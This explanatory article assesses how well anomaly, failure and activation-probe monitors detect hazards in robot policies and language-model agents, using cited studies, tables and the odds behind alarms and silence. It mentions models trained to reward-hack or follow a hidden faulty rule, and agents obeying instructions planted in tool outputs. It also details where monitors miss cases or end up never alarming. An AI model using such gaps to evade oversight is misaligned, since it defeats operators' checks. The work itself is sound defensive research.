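The agent's own habits can also cause false alarms. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had always learned to go from the left of a door to a goal on the right, so it had no reason to look back through the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted contact with it as the true novelty. The detector also reacted to the unfamiliar view back through the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. A capable agent takes efficient routes, so there are many harmless situations it never experiences.

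### When the internal state leaves out the hazard

World models can omit small objects from their codes. If a road with a mattress on it has the same code as an empty road, the mattress changes none of the distributions in the bound. Both sides of the inequality then stay the same, and the detector doesn't flag the mattress. Prediction error may rise when the car hits the mattress and jolts, but by then it is too late to avoid the collision.

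Domberg and Schildbach's method compares predictions with real observations instead of with codes, so the mattress would add some error. But with camera images, a plain average over pixels would dilute that error, and they advise using a better image comparison. Neither method can respond to a property that no sensor measures until its effects show, as with the heavy box in the robot-arm study.

Before relying on surprise to detect danger, engineers can test whether the world model encodes the critical object. They can render pairs of frames that differ only in that object, pass both through the model, and compare the two distributions over codes. If the difference is no larger than that between two ordinary frames, an alarm based on those codes receives almost no information about the object.

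The result may not hold for another world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues used a transformer-based model for Freeway, the AUROC for detecting cars that stopped moving fell from 0.985 to 0.681, and the alarm came 13 steps late. They connect this to game states that appeared too rarely in the transformer's training.

### Robot policies driven by vision and language

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl". Developers build VLAs to attempt tasks they weren't trained on, so novelty is a particularly poor reason to stop them. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 30% to 60% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 80% to 90% on familiar ones. If a perfect detector stopped the robot on every unfamiliar task, it would also stop the 30% to 60% of those runs that would have succeeded.

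The paper's alternative is a failure detector, also called SAFE. Researchers run the VLA many times, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a small network to predict the label from the VLA's internal features. They then test the network on the training tasks and on tasks left out of training.

Training on failures gave SAFE almost no advantage over the best out-of-distribution score on seen tasks, and a modest one on unseen tasks. Averaged across four combinations of VLA and simulator, the SAFE version that did better on unseen tasks had an AUROC of 0.814 on seen tasks and 0.780 on unseen ones. The best out-of-distribution score, which is based on the nearest stored features, had 0.813 and 0.739. With one of the VLAs, π0-FAST, this nearest-neighbour score had a higher AUROC than SAFE on unseen tasks, 0.846 compared with 0.804.

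These baselines used failed runs as well as successful ones, so they weren't pure novelty scores. The nearest-neighbour score, for instance, is the distance to features from successful runs minus the distance to features from failed ones. An engineer who has only successful runs can't expect the same results.

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even though the robot behaves normally at first in most of these runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this without needing anyone to mark when the failure began. Its training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

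The table gives balanced accuracy over failed and successful runs, so a detector that raised an alarm on every run would score 0.5. All the detectors had access to failed runs.

| Detector | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0, seen | π0, unseen | π0.5, seen | π0.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.670 | 0.513 | 0.788 | 0.634 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.639 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.535 | 0.704 |
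| SAFE | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.713 |

Trained detectors did best overall, but they also did worse on unseen tasks. With π0.5, which ran on a different benchmark from the other two policies, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell to 0.641 on unseen tasks, below the nearest-neighbour score. Hide-and-Seek fell to 0.713, which beat nearest neighbours by 0.009, much less than the variation between random splits of the tasks. A balanced accuracy of 0.713 could mean catching 71% of failures while stopping 29% of successful runs.

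On a real robot arm handling cubes, SAFE's score fell from 0.992 on seen tasks to 0.797 on an unseen one, and Hide-and-Seek's fell from 0.966 to 0.914. Neither score fell in a set of kitchen tasks. Each of these results on unseen tasks comes from only 40 runs.

Park and colleagues kept the "unseen" tasks out of the detector's training, but not out of the policy's. For the real arm, they had fine-tuned the VLA on 25 demonstrations of every task, including the unseen ones. A task new to both the policy and the detector could be harder.

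The detectors differed more in timing than in accuracy. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video, and human raters agreed with 91% of a sample of its judgments. On average, Hide-and-Seek's correct alarms came 2% to 8% of the run's length before that point, while SAFE's came 27% after it on unseen tasks with OpenVLA. These averages exclude the failures each detector missed, and they don't show whether stopping the robot at the alarm would have prevented any damage.

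Both studies define failure as not completing the task, so a robot that freezes harmlessly counts as a failure, while one that knocks a pan off the stove may count as a success if it still delivers the carrot. The studies therefore don't test how well these detectors predict harm.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as commands, messages or orders. Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that hardly affect the text. The command to delete a folder is the same whether or not the folder has a backup, so any detector that scores only the command will give both cases the same score.

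Suppose a purchasing agent usually orders 100 boxes, and one day orders 1,000. Under a language model, the extra zero might add 6 bits of surprisal, while writing a thank-you note in Welsh instead of English might add 200. An alarm based on likelihood would therefore rank the harmless note as far more anomalous than the expensive order. Scoring the whole conversation would include more of the relevant facts, but they might be only a few words among thousands.

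*SAFE* reports a related test on two of its VLAs, which choose robot movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model chooses words. The researchers used the token probabilities as failure scores, and the average AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. This is weak evidence about language-model agents, because robot movements aren't prose and the test concerned failed tasks rather than harmful actions.

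Another approach is to look for unusual activity inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise use of the faulty rule on harder questions with names not used in that training.

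The Mahalanobis distance on internal activations gave an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often easy on arithmetic questions, where some detectors reached 1.000. But on questions about city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty mode, the detectors averaged only 0.494 and 0.528. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but say that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

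Their results also show that detecting an odd mode is different from detecting an error. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the Mahalanobis distance was no better at detecting the faulty mode when the rule changed the answer. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the rule gave the right answer and 0.790 when its answer differed from Alice's. For Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. These models only answered questions, so even their wrong answers provide little evidence about harmful actions by an agent.

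Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. Johnston and colleagues counted how many of each input's active features had never been active on trusted questions. For Llama, this count gave an AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the two scores correlated at 0.99. The likelihood of the activations under a normalizing flow did much worse, at 0.581.

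*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does not use the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as an alarm. In principle, that error has the same weakness as pixel error. The paper describes the training objective as the usual mean squared error plus a constraint that keeps few features active. Suppose the autoencoder leaves out a critical concept that makes up 1% of the squared length of the activations. If the error on ordinary text varies between 10% and 20%, the missing concept is easily lost in that variation. The paper defines detection as telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so a good result on that task wouldn't establish a link to harm.

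A detector trained on bad behaviour avoids part of this problem. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) concerns models that get a high score without doing the intended task. Its sparse autoencoders learn from both normal models and models trained to cheat, and a classifier uses their features to distinguish the two kinds of model. Cheating is not novel to these autoencoders, so high reconstruction error would be a poor sign of it.

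Gao tested trained detectors, not novelty scores, on an agent that uses software tools. In the AgentDojo benchmark, some tool outputs contain planted instructions. Small classifiers, called probes, used the agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, it detected four.

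An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 5 of 100 harmless cases score above every unsafe case, and every unsafe case scores above the other 95. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 5% misses every unsafe case.

Thresholds didn't always transfer either. With a different probe on AgentDojo, the 10% setting caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases with harmless attempts. These recall figures are imprecise because AgentDojo had two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Probes did better on two other benchmarks, neither of which involved an agent using tools. Combined with scores based on the visible text, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of upcoming refusals at the 5% setting.

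### What an alarm or a silence supports

How much an operator can learn from a monitor depends on its recall r for a particular hazard and its false alarm rate f, with harmless novelty included. An alarm multiplies the odds of the hazard by r/f, and silence multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). Suppose the hazard occurs in one run in 1,000 and the false alarm rate is 5%:

| Recall for this hazard | Probability of the hazard after an alarm | Probability after silence |
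|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.011% |
| 60% | 1.2% | 0.042% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 0.095% |
| 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Even with a recall of 90%, about 98 of every 100 alarms are false. An alarm can still justify slowing down or asking a person, if the disruption is small compared with the possible harm. The operator can conclude that the input differs from the training data in some way the score measures, and that good results on familiar inputs are no longer a reason for confidence. The alarm doesn't identify the difference or show that it is dangerous.

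When a monitor raises no alarm, the operator knows only that the score stayed below the threshold. To conclude that a hazard is less likely, the operator needs to know the monitor's recall for that hazard, measured at the same threshold and under similar conditions. At a recall of 5%, silence is no evidence about whether the hazard is present, because the monitor is just as likely to be silent with the hazard as without it. If nobody has measured the recall, the operator doesn't know which row of the table applies.

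A monitor can also fail to raise alarms because it has no usable threshold. If engineers set the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the probability that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% only when m is at least 59. Another of Gao's tests, with an agent operating business software, had only 23 such cases. No threshold met the requirement, so the monitor was set never to raise an alarm. On a dashboard, it could look the same as a working monitor that had detected nothing unusual.

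A long period without accidents is evidence of safety whether or not a monitor was running. If 1,000 independent runs end without harm, the true rate of harm is probably below about 0.3%. This estimate comes from checking the outcomes, and it holds only while conditions stay similar.

### Separate checks for the rest

Action limits restrict what an agent may do, no matter how familiar the situation looks. Engineers can cap a robot arm's force, give a software agent read-only access, or require a person's approval before it deletes anything. A limit of 200 boxes per order stops the order for 1,000 whether or not its text is unusual. That limit doesn't stop ten orders of 100, so the agent also needs a limit on the daily total. When the evidence can't support an alarm threshold, Gao recommends giving the agent only the access it needs and passing doubtful cases to a person.

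Outcome monitors check what has happened, such as the force on a gripper, an account balance or a pan's temperature. They can catch harm from familiar inputs, which a novelty detector isn't designed to do, but they may react too late. Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to use falling reward as their alarm for this reason. Measuring near misses gives an earlier signal. For example, a drone's penalty can rise before it touches an obstacle. For irreversible harm, such as sending a private file to the wrong person, the monitor has to check the action before the agent takes it.

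Failure detectors cover some of the time in between. Some, such as SAFE and Hide-and-Seek, are trained on failed runs. Others can monitor the relationships between objects that matter to a task. Agia combines two detectors that need only successful runs and a description of the task. One compares each new plan of movements with the overlapping part of the previous plan and raises an alarm if the plans keep changing. The other uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing, which can reveal that the robot has stalled. Together they detected over 97% of failures in tests with one type of robot policy.

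That result may not carry over to larger policies. *SAFE* applied the plan-comparison method to VLAs, but sampled 10 possible plans at each step instead of the original work's 256 because sampling is slow. The method's average AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.651.

These checks help most when they don't share a weakness. If two monitors use the same camera and it can't resolve a cable across the lane, both will miss the cable. A laser scanner that can detect the cable gives the car a chance to brake even if the controller and every camera-based monitor treat the road as clear.
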